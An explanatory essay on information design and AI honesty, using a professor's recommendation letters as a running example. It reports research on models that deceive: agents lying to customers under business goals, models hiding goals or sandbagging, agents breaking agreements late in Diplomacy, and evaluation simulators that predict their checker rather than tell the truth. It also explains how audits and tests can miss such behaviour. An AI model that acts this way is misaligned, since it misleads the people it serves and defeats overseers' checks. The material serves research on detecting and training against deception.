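The shape of the plot determines how honest a policy the speaker will promise. Full disclosure is best for the speaker if the plot bends upwards everywhere, and disclosing nothing is best if it bends downwards everywhere. A professor paid the square of the employer's belief that a student is strong would promise complete honesty, because that earns 1/3 per student, while the half-and-half policy earns only 1/6. A designer who controls how the professor is paid could use this to encourage honesty.

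Bringing the two sides' interests closer together doesn't always help. Suppose a weak hire costs the employer only 0.4 instead of 1. The employer then hires everyone even without letters, for an average profit of 0.07, so the professor has no reason to tell it anything. With honest letters, the employer would have earned an average of 1/3.

### In what sense the letters are truthful

If praise means "this student is strong", half of the praise is false, and the professor knows which half. Those false letters are neither truthful nor honest by the standards that Friedl and colleagues set for single answers. Yet the employer has no false beliefs, because it knows the policy and correctly gives each praised student an even chance of being strong.

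The professor could also remove the false statements without changing anything else. It could define praise as "I recommend hiring this student". Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a speaker never loses by restricting itself to recommendations that the listener will follow. Or it could set an easy exam that every strong student and half of the weak ones pass, and praise students by accurately reporting that they passed. The employer learns exactly the same thing from all three versions, but a fact-checker would object only to the original wording.

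The employer learns something from the letters but doesn't benefit from it. Without letters, it gives an average probability of 5/9 to the truth about each student. The half-and-half policy raises this to 2/3, and honest letters would raise it to 1. But information benefits the employer only if it leads to better decisions, and here the only change is that the employer hires students on whom it breaks even. Announcing a policy therefore protects the listener from being fooled but doesn't guarantee it any benefit. It also doesn't protect outsiders, since someone who reads a single letter without knowing the policy would probably take the praise at face value.

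### Speakers who can withhold but not falsify

Kamenica and Gentzkow contrast their model with the earlier disclosure games of Grossman (1981) and Milgrom (1981), in which the speaker must tell the truth but not necessarily the whole truth. For example, the professor might hold an official test result for each student and be able to attach it to the letter or leave it out, but not forge it.

In such games, withholding a result suggests that it is bad. Suppose the tests give grades from 1 to 5, all equally common, and an employer pays each student a salary equal to the grade it expects. The professor wants high salaries. If it never attached results, every student would get 3, so it gains by revealing the 4s and 5s. The remaining students then average 2, so it gains by revealing the 3s as well. That leaves an average of 1.5, so the professor reveals the 2s. Only students with a 1 are left,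 so the employer correctly takes silence to mean a 1, and the professor has in effect revealed every grade without having promised to.

When there are only strong and weak students, this takes one step. The professor attaches results only for strong students, the employer hires only those students, and the professor and employer each get a payoff of 1/3.

The argument depends on the employer knowing that the professor has the result. If half of the students never took the test, the professor can withhold weak results, and the employer can't tell those students from the untested ones. A student with no reported result then has a one in five chance of being strong. The employer rejects all of these students, including the strong ones who weren't tested, and its profit falls to 1/6. A designer who relies on disclosure should therefore record what the speaker has observed, so that the listener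 can tell withholding from ignorance.

Even under disclosure rules, the professor can choose an easy exam. Kamenica and Gentzkow consider a speaker who publicly chooses a test, sees the result in private, and can then conceal the result but not falsify it. The possible outcomes are the same as when the speaker must report everything, so the professor can still get 2/3. A designer who wants a better outcome for the employer has to control which test the professor uses.

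### Obedience constraints

The condition that kept the employer following the letters is an example of an obedience constraint. It requires that a listener who receives a recommendation can't do better by taking some other action. For each recommended action a and each alternative b, the sum over all possible facts of

chance of the fact × chance of recommending a × (listener's payoff from a − payoff from b)

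must be at least zero. The letter game has two such constraints:

praise: (1/3)p − (2/3)q ≥ 0

no praise: (2/3)(1 − q) − (1/3)(1 − p) ≥ 0

If the condition on praise holds, so does the other, because the employer is already inclined not to hire. The professor's payoff and both constraints are linear in p and q, so standard software can find the best policy quickly, even in games with many more facts and actions.

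Zhang and Zhu (2021), in *Informational Design of Dynamic Multi-Agent System*, study agents that each choose one signal from several sources before acting, so a designer who controls one source must make its signal worth choosing as well as worth obeying. If the employer had time to read only one professor's letters, and another professor's letters were worth 0.1 per student, our professor's letters would have to be worth at least as much.

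### Training with constraints instead of a promise

Lin and colleagues wanted agents to learn persuasion without an announced policy. In their method, the professor's training objective includes the employer's obedience constraints. Each update raises the professor's reward. If a constraint fails, the update also pushes the policy back towards satisfying it, with a strength the designer sets in advance.

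They changed the constraints to suit agents that are still learning. If each signal recommends one exact action, the listener can only obey or ignore it, and a few bad recommendations early in training can lead it to ignore them all. Their extended constraints allow signals that describe the situation instead. The listener's usual response to the signal it got must serve it at least as well as its usual response to any other signal would have. For praise in the letter game, this becomes

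(chance of hiring after praise − chance of hiring without it) × [(1/3)p − (2/3)q] ≥ 0

If the employer ignores the letters, the first factor is zero and the constraint holds whatever the professor writes. The constraint alone therefore doesn't exclude the uninformative equilibrium, but requiring a result above zero does.

Their other contribution is the signaling gradient, a new update rule for the speaker. It adds a term to the ordinary policy gradient for how the employer's choice would shift as the letter changes:

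value of the employer's action to the professor × (change in log chance of the letter + change in log chance of the employer's action)

To calculate the added term, the training program passes information back through the employer's network, so the designer needs access to both agents during training but not afterwards.

If the employer's policy stays fixed during the update, the ordinary gradient is already correct on average, so Lin and colleagues' argument that it is biased without this term is doubtful. The added term made no visible difference in the letter game, where the constraints determined the outcome.

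| Training method | Outcome reached | Professor's payoff there | Employer's payoff there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient or signaling gradient, no constraints | Uninformative | 0 | 0 |
| DIAL, which uses only the employer's learning signal | Honest | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Either gradient with obedience constraints | Persuasive | Just under 2/3 | Just above 0 |

The constraints replaced a commitment by the professor to its announced policy. The persuasive outcome isn't an equilibrium of the one-off game, so only the penalty in training stops the professor from praising more weak students. Retraining the professor on its own reward alone would make it inflate its letters again.

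The signaling gradient did matter in a harder game, Reaching Goals. A listener moves around a grid looking for a green apple, and sees only its own position. The speaker sees everything but wants the listener to reach a red apple, which is usually somewhere else. Each agent earns a reward only when the listener reaches that agent's apple, and pays a penalty at every step for the listener's distance from it. The speaker therefore has to guide the listener towards green apples often enough that it keeps following hints towards red ones. Lin and colleagues found that the signaling gradient was essential to good results on 3 × 3 and 5 × 5 grids. It may help by giving the speaker more detailed information about the listener's responses, even if the ordinary gradient isn't biased.

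The speaker received less reward when the listener could see more of the grid. Lin and colleagues measured success mainly by the speaker's reward, and they acknowledge that speakers in such games typically learn deceptive strategies. Their method sustains communication between agents with different interests but does not aim to keep it honest.

### Buying honesty with a margin

A designer who wants more for the employer can require it to gain a minimum amount, m, from following the letters. If the professor praises every strong student, the condition is

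1/3 − (2/3)q ≥ m

so it may praise at most 1/2 − 1.5m of the weak ones. For a margin of 0.1, that is 35%.

| Employer's required gain per student | Most weak students praised | Chance that a praised student is strong | Professor's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.67 |
| 0.05 | 42.5% | 54% | 0.62 |
| 0.1 | 35% | 59% | 0.57 |
| 0.2 | 20% | 71% | 0.47 |
| 0.3 | 5% | 91% | 0.37 |
| 1/3 | 0% | 100% | 0.33 |

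The two payoffs always add up to 2/3, so adding margin raises the employer's payoff by as much as it lowers the professor's. Even full honesty leaves the professor much better off than cheap talk, which yields 0, so the professor should accept any margin in the table if the alternative is not being believed.

In Lin and colleagues' experiments, the margin that made the professor more honest applies to the sum of the constraints over pairs of signals, so a setting of 0.15 doesn't mean that the employer gained 0.15 per student.

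The margin can also come from a rival professor whose letters are worth 0.1, or from an employer that refuses to hire anyone with less than a 59% chance of being strong. But that employer would have to bind itself too, because once a letter implies a 55% chance, hiring the student is profitable, and a professor who expects the employer to give in will write such letters.

### Persuading while still learning the odds

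So far, the professor has known exactly how many students are strong. A platform that advises thousands of people usually has to learn such facts as it goes. *Sequential Information Design* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) models this as a Markov persuasion process. One of its examples is a ride-sharing company that knows where passengers are waiting but can't order its freelance drivers to go there.

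At each step, a new listener arrives and the speaker publicly commits to a policy. The speaker then sees the private facts and recommends an action, and the listener acts and leaves. The action affects the next listener's situation, as when a driver who goes to the airport is no longer available in the city centre. The speaker wants the highest total reward over all steps, while each listener considers only its own step. If the listener also plans ahead, finding even a nearly optimal policy is provably intractable to compute in general.

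The speaker knows what the listeners want but has to learn its own rewards, how actions change the situation, and the odds of the private facts. A mistake about the odds can have serious consequences. Suppose one student in three is strong, but the professor's data are consistent with any share from 30% to 36%.

| Share of strong students the professor assumes | Weak students it praises | Employer's profit from following | Professor's actual payoff |
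|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 43% | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| 33.3% | 50% | 0 | 0.67 |
| 36% | 56% | −0.04 | 0 |

The professor loses 0.05 by assuming too few strong students but loses everything by assuming too many, because an employer who knows the true odds then stops hiring. Wu and colleagues' algorithm, OP4, therefore uses only policies that listeners would follow under every set of odds consistent with the data. Such a policy always exists, because listeners will follow fully honest recommendations whatever the odds are. By contrast, OP4 overestimates its own rewards from actions it has rarely seen, so that it recommends them often enough to learn about them.

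They prove that the total reward lost while learning grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes, so with a hundred times as many episodes, the average loss per episode falls to about a tenth. The result requires each action to be clearly the best one for listeners in at least some minimum share of cases.

Uncertainty about the odds also benefits listeners at first, because it makes the professor praise fewer weak students, just as a required margin would. This benefit disappears as the professor gathers data.

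### Persuasion with language models

*Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) moves these games into ordinary language. Language models play the letter game with a written description of each student and a full letter in place of a single symbol. The method searches over prompts without changing the models' weights. A prompt might tell the professor how much detail to give about a student's background. The search starts with a few prompts for each side, works out the equilibrium among them, adds new prompts that do well against that equilibrium, and repeats. The prompts also express the commitment and the obedience constraints. Li and colleagues report that the method reproduces the classical results and finds effective strategies in richer versions of the games, including courtroom scenes.

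People can read a prompt, so a speaker could announce its policy by publishing one. But the letters a model writes depend on its weights as well as its prompt, so an employer who reads "praise about half of the weak students" can't tell from that whether the model follows the instruction.

Other researchers have borrowed the framework without keeping the commitment. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, trained a model with 3 billion parameters to win support for claims taken from debate collections. A second model, which didn't learn, played the listener, and the speaker's reward was

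value of the listener's final position to the speaker − value of its position without a message

The trained model became about as persuasive as much larger ones, and its gains carried over to other listener models. Cheng and You describe this kind of persuasion as revealing information strategically without deception, but their training doesn't rule deception out. The listener sees the message but no announced policy, and the reward contains no term for accuracy. The listener also can't learn, so if the speaker misleads it, it never learns to discount the speaker's messages.

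*Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (2025) addresses the missing announcement by having the persuader disclose its type during the conversation, in semi-formal or fully natural language, so the listener can reason from it. But this disclosure is itself a message, and unless someone can check it, a dishonest speaker can claim to be honest.

This theory assumes that the listener interprets messages by Bayes's rule, whereas *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) argues for simulating how people actually decide. The policy that benefits the professor most is particularly sensitive to this assumption. An employer who hires only students with at least a 52% chance of being good would reject every student praised under the half-and-half policy, and the professor would gain nothing.

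### What could bind a trained model

Kamenica and Gentzkow list situations where people can make such commitments. US prosecutors must by law disclose evidence that favours the accused. Schools fix their grading policies in advance. Researchers must register a clinical trial before enrolling patients if they want a major journal to consider it, and departing from the registered design can invalidate the study. Sometimes the listener observes everything directly, as when a software company offers a free trial.

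A trained model seems well suited to commitment because its developer can freeze its weights, which stops it from learning to inflate its letters after the employer starts trusting them. To prove that nobody has swapped the model, the developer can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights, a short code that would change if anyone altered them, and let an auditor compare it with the fingerprint of the model in use.

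Even with the weights frozen, the operator can influence the letters by changing the prompt or choosing what the model sees about each student, so the commitment has to cover these too. It also has to cover randomness, because a policy of praising half of the weak students depends on something like a coin flip, and the operator can rerun the model whenever the result is unfavourable. With two attempts per student, 75% of weak students get praise, and a praised student has only a 40% chance of being strong. The employer then loses money by hiring, even though every letter came from the approved model. To prevent this, the two sides could take the random numbers from a public source that neither controls and use one draw per student. A completely honest policy needs no random draws, so it is easier to verify than the professor's favourite policy.

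The employer also has to know what policy the frozen weights produce. Nobody can determine this by inspecting the weights, so someone has to test the model. If the professor has promised to praise at most 35% of weak students but actually praises 50%, a test on about 40 weak students will usually reveal the difference. The test is informative only if the model treats test students like real ones.

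The employer can replace some of this testing by counting how many letters praise the student. A professor who praises all strong students and 35% of weak ones praises 57% of students overall, and one who praises 50% of weak students praises 67%. The employer can detect that difference after about 100 letters without finding out how good any of the students were.

Better still, the employer can limit the number directly. Suppose it accepts at most 100 letters of praise for every 300 students. Since the professor cares only about the number of hires, it no longer gains by praising a weak student in place of a strong one, and even a tiny reward for accuracy would make it choose the strong ones. The letters would then be almost completely honest, but not perfectly so, because the number of strong students in a group of 300 typically differs from 100 by six or seven. The professor would have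 to leave out some strong students or would have letters left over for weak ones. The limit also fails if the professor has favourites, since it could give them the letters of praise.

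## Testing whether truthfulness survives new conditions

A designer can freeze a trained professor and count its false letters, but finding none shows only that it writes truthfully about the students in the test. Two professors can write the same number of false letters for different reasons, and the difference may matter only after training ends.

### Two professors with the same record

Suppose the designer can't see how good students are, so it gives each one an exam and gives the professor a reward of 1 whenever the letter matches the result. During training, the exam is always right. One professor learns to report its belief about each student, and another learns to predict the exam result. Both earn the full reward, so training doesn't favour either.

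Later, some weak students pay for coaching that gets them through the exam, and both professors can tell who they are.

| Student | Exam result | Professor who reports its belief | Professor who predicts the exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Pass | "Strong" | "Strong" |
| Weak | Fail | "Weak" | "Weak" |
| Weak but coached (never seen in training) | Pass | "Weak" | "Strong" |

If a quarter of the weak students get coaching, an employer who trusts the exam-predicting professor earns 1/6 per student instead of 1/3.

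Adding coached students to the training would make things worse if the exam still decided the reward. The belief-reporting professor would lose reward on each of them, and training would gradually turn it into an exam predictor.

### What the impossibility result proves

Friedl and colleagues study this problem, known as eliciting latent knowledge. A fact is latent if the developers can't observe it, so their reward can't depend on it directly. They call a speaker like the exam-predicting professor an evaluation simulator.

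One result seems to make honesty easy to train. An agent is robustly capable if it picks the best policy for its objective however the probabilities in its environment change. Earlier work showed that an agent close to this standard must have a nearly accurate model of how its environment works. Suppose the agent's observations always determine the answer to a question. An accurate model would give the true answer a probability of 1, so the agent's best guess is the true answer once its error falls below one half. Below that threshold, the honest policies are exactly the truthful ones.

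Both conditions matter. In their example, a football referee relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. If the referee repeats a linesman's mistake, the call is honest but false, because nothing the referee saw showed what the right call was. Another referee has perfect linesmen, and so has the information, but overrules a correct call because of an inaccurate model, the mistaken belief that the linesmen have taken bribes.

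The theorem implies only that capable agents' honest answers are true, not that the agents are honest. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) tests whether language models lie under pressure. Models trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87), but not reliably more honest.

Friedl and colleagues then prove two results about checkers:

- If the checker makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator.
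- If the checker makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an evaluation simulator.

The proof of the second result, the impossibility theorem, follows the example of the two professors. In every training situation, the goals "say what is true" and "say what the checker believes" have the same best answers. A speaker with either goal therefore gets a perfect score, and a training method that accepts any speaker with a perfect score may produce either speaker.

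### Assumptions and gaps

The proofs assume that developers and agent divide the world into the same variables, that questions are unambiguous, and that the agent isn't mistaken about what it observes. The theorem on honesty and truth and the one on predictable mistakes also assume that an answer affects only the agent's reward, so they don't directly cover a letter that gets someone hired. The impossibility theorem doesn't need this assumption.

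Training that looks only at behaviour, and is indifferent between speakers that do equally well, can't guarantee honesty. This doesn't establish how likely training is to go wrong. Real training methods aren't indifferent, because neural networks tend to learn simple rules first. Developers can hope that reporting a belief is simpler than modelling a checker, but some rules that exploit a checker's errors are also very simple, such as "agree with the user".

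A designer can also look for a better checker or examine the speaker's internal workings. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* reports that 32 of 197 proposals for eliciting latent knowledge won prizes, although most explored approaches the centre had already considered.

In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) tried describing the checker to the model. Their model judged whether a user's answer to an addition problem was right. Rejecting a wrong answer earned a reward of 1, while accepting it earned a reward between 0.5 and 1.5, called the "suggestibility" score. If these scores average 1, a model that doesn't know the score earns as much on average by flattering users as by correcting them. They put the score in the prompt during training, then tested the model with a suggestibility of 0%, which it had not seen in training.

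The model wrongly agreed with users 21.6% of the time, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without the descriptions and 47.6% for one trained with shuffled descriptions. However, three of the nine training runs failed to overcome the original model's tendency to agree. In a separate experiment on political writing, descriptions of the bias in the training data raised even-handedness from 49.8% to 64.8%, but the original model scored 82.0% before this training.

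The method seems to improve the checker without preventing the speaker from predicting it. The impossibility theorem still applies, because training doesn't determine how the model will interpret a description it has never seen.

### Five changes to test

A designer can test a trained professor by changing one condition at a time.

| Change | What the designer does | Failure it can reveal | Result that counts as failure |
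|---|---|---|---|
| New listeners | Pairs the professor with unfamiliar employers, some trusting and some suspicious | A private code, or lies aimed at those who believe them | Trusting employers get more false praise, or new employers can't learn to use the letters |
| Larger stakes | Tells the professor that a hire is now worth 5 instead of 1 | Honesty that lasts only while lying costs more than it gains | False praise rises with the value of a hire |
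| Questions the checker couldn't settle | Asks about coached students whose quality it knows from another source | Predicting the checker | Letters match the exam where the exam is wrong |
| No audits | Tells the professor that a random half of its letters are exempt | Honesty only under audit | The exempt half contains more false praise |
| A final round | Tells the professor which letter is its last | Honesty only to protect future trust | The last letters contain more false praise than earlier ones about similar students |

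A frozen professor can respond only to its inputs. If the audits were removed but its inputs stayed the same, its behavior wouldn't change, and if it has no input for the value of a hire, it can't respond when that value rises. In such cases, the designer can continue training a copy under the new conditions and see how soon false praise appears. This tests whether the professor would stay honest while it keeps learning, not whether the frozen version is honest.

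The designer needs another way to know the truth about questions the checker couldn't settle. The designer could reserve an expensive check, such as a long work trial, for testing, or create cases with known answers. Friedl and colleagues describe an agent trained to label code as correct or incorrect, using code that an engineer can check. A tester could plant bugs too subtle for the engineer to find and see whether the agent reports them.

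The designer also has to separate lies from ignorance. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) first asks the model the same question with no customer present and no incentive to lie, then scores only the cases where the model answered correctly.

Small tests can miss untruthful behavior. If the professor writes no false letters about 100 weak students, the true rate of false letters could still be as high as 3%. If the professor falsely praises 5% of weak students when audited and 15% when not, the designer needs about 140 weak students in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

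An average over all rounds can also hide a failure in the final round. In Kramár and colleagues' Diplomacy experiments, the tuned agreement-breaking agent usually broke its first agreement late in the game, so a designer who tested only the early turns would probably have called it honest. Designers should therefore count false messages by their position in the sequence.

A failed test doesn't necessarily mean the training method was bad. A professor who is honest because of audits has reason to lie without them. Friedl and colleagues draw a similar distinction between their problem and auction design, where the rules make honest bidding the best strategy only because the winner actually gets the object. They want training to produce a speaker that stays honest even when honesty brings no reward. A designer who will keep the audits running can accept a speaker that is honest only because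 of them, but should test what happens if they stop.

### Partners from other training runs

Researchers who study learned codes test new listeners with a standard method called cross-play. They train several speaker-listener pairs separately, match each speaker with listeners from other runs, and compare the new pairs' scores with those of the original pairs. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) used the method for agents playing a cooperative game. *Exploring Zero-Shot Emergent Communication in Embodied Multi-Agent Populations* (2020) applied it to senders and receivers that had never influenced each other's training.

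According to *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025), agents that train together often develop arbitrary conventions that work only among themselves, as happened in the light-bulb game. *Learning Multi-Agent Communication with Contrastive Learning* (2023) found that agents trained by different methods communicated particularly badly with each other.

A low cross-play score doesn't prove dishonesty, though. Suppose several professors write honest letters, but half use signal 1 for strong students and half use signal 0. An employer earns 1/3 per student from a professor who shares its code. With a professor who uses the opposite code, it hires all the weak students and none of the strong ones, losing 2/3 per student. Its average over unfamiliar professors is therefore −1/6.

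To find the cause, the designer can give the new employer a few dozen letters about students of known quality, let it learn the code, and test it on other students. If its profit returns to 1/3, the two sides merely had different conventions. If it still can't profit, the letters probably carry too little information.

Separately trained agents can sometimes use the same code from the start. *Quasi-Equivalence Discovery for Zero-Shot Emergent Communication* (2021) achieved this in a setting where messages take effort to send and some meanings are more common than others. In the letter game, every pair could use the easier-to-send signal for weak students, who make up two thirds of the total. *Drawing with Strangers* (2026) found that agents that communicate through sketches were easier for outside groups to understand when trained in larger populations. Being easier to understand does not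 make a speaker honest, since a professor can praise every student, including the weak ones, in plain English.

A gap in accuracy between familiar and unfamiliar listeners is more suspicious when agents write in ordinary language. Suppose that in the MONA loan experiment, the rewriter's usual partner was right 90% of the time, while a stranger reading the same text was right only 70% of the time, the best anyone could do from the applicant's cash flow alone. The partner would probably be getting information from something else, such as tone.

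The unfamiliar listener should come from a different model family if possible, because a copy of the original listener may respond to the same code, as the frozen copy did in that experiment. Sarkar and colleagues applied a similar idea during training by using a frozen crewmate.

### How language models respond to a new incentive

The 2026 study that starts by checking the model's knowledge introduced KnownLieBench, a set of 112 customer-service cases. In 64 of them, the customer is owed something, such as a refund to their card. The model plays the company's agent and talks to a simulated customer under one of three instructions: follow the policy accurately, pursue a business goal such as avoiding cash refunds, or deny the customer's claim and invent a reason.

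Across 18 models, agents given only the business goal lied in about a quarter of the scored cases, and agents told to deceive lied in about 69%. With the neutral instruction, the reported lying rates were at most 2.1%. With the business goal alone, DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied in over half of the cases, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 almost never did.

These figures include false claims about fees or deadlines, which the knowledge check doesn't cover. For 15 of the models, the average rate with a business goal was 21.9%, or 14.7% when the researchers counted only lies in conversations where the agent never revealed what the customer was owed.

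The researchers also varied how much the customer trusted the agent. Among the 11 models that lied most, the lying rate stayed near 38%, but the share of lies that succeeded rose from 18% with suspicious customers to 58% with trusting ones. A designer who relied on customers to catch lies would have thought the agents were more honest with trusting customers.

They then trained two open models to be more honest and tested them on new cases with the same kind of business goal. Some versions learned from conversations in which the customer got what they were owed, and others from conversations that a judge had labelled free of lies.

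| Model | What earned the reward | Method | Lying before | Lying after | 95% range for the change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Correct outcome | Imitating the best conversations | 51% | 40% | −18 to −3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Correct outcome | Direct preference optimization | 51% | 45% | −14 to +2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Correct outcome | Reinforcement learning | 51% | 49% | −10 to +6 |
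| Llama-3.1-8B | No lies | Imitating the best conversations | 47% | 45% | −11 to +6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No lies | Direct preference optimization | 47% | 46% | −10 to +7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Correct outcome | Imitating the best conversations | 21% | 18% | −19 to +14 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Correct outcome | Direct preference optimization | 21% | 17% | −20 to +12 |

All seven estimates showed improvement, but only one improvement was clear, and the model that showed it still lied in 40% of cases. The training runs were small, so longer ones might do better.

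### Transfer from unrelated honesty training

In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested transfer across a larger change in conditions. They trained Anthropic's Claude models on examples unrelated to the later tests. In one kind of example, a car-repair assistant is instructed to play down safety problems and admits this when asked. In another, an assistant admits that its previous answer was a lie.

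They then measured honesty in five settings:

- A prompt gives the model a role that puts pressure on it to lie.
- The user implies a harmful purpose, and the model gives wrong answers that it gets right when the question is neutral.
- The model does badly at mathematics unless the prompt contains a password.
- The model follows an encrypted instruction and denies knowing about it.
- The model has a hidden goal from earlier training and denies having it.

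Honesty training raised the average honesty rate from 27% to 52%, and adding a prompt that asked for honesty raised it to 65%. Earlier training had taught the models to lie in three of the settings, so any further training might have raised the rate by making them forget that lesson. Wang and colleagues tested this by training on other material, such as computer code and web text, and honesty training did clearly better.

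The combined method reached about 80% or more in the role, harmful-purpose and encrypted-instruction settings. The hidden-goal setting was the hardest, and honesty there was 36% after honesty training and 10% with prompting alone. The role setting resembles some of the training examples, so success there is weaker evidence of transfer. Wang and colleagues are also unsure how well the model with the hidden goal knows that goal. If it doesn't know the goal well, some of its denials could be honest. More elaborate methods, including reading truth from the model's internal activity and training a separate honest persona, did no better than simple training and prompting.

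*Spilling the Beans* (2025) reports that training a model to admit its factual mistakes also made it more likely to admit hidden objectives. The prompt contained both the objectives and a strong instruction to conceal them. The paper acknowledges that such prompting is a weak incentive and that objectives learned in training might behave differently. The low score for the hidden goal in Wang and colleagues' tests is consistent with that concern.

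Studies that train models to lie also depend on the models knowing the truth. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving found that many existing test models can't be shown to believe the opposite of what they say. If a model's earlier training changed its beliefs as well as its answers, its false statements may be mistakes, and a later rise in correct answers wouldn't show that it had become more honest.
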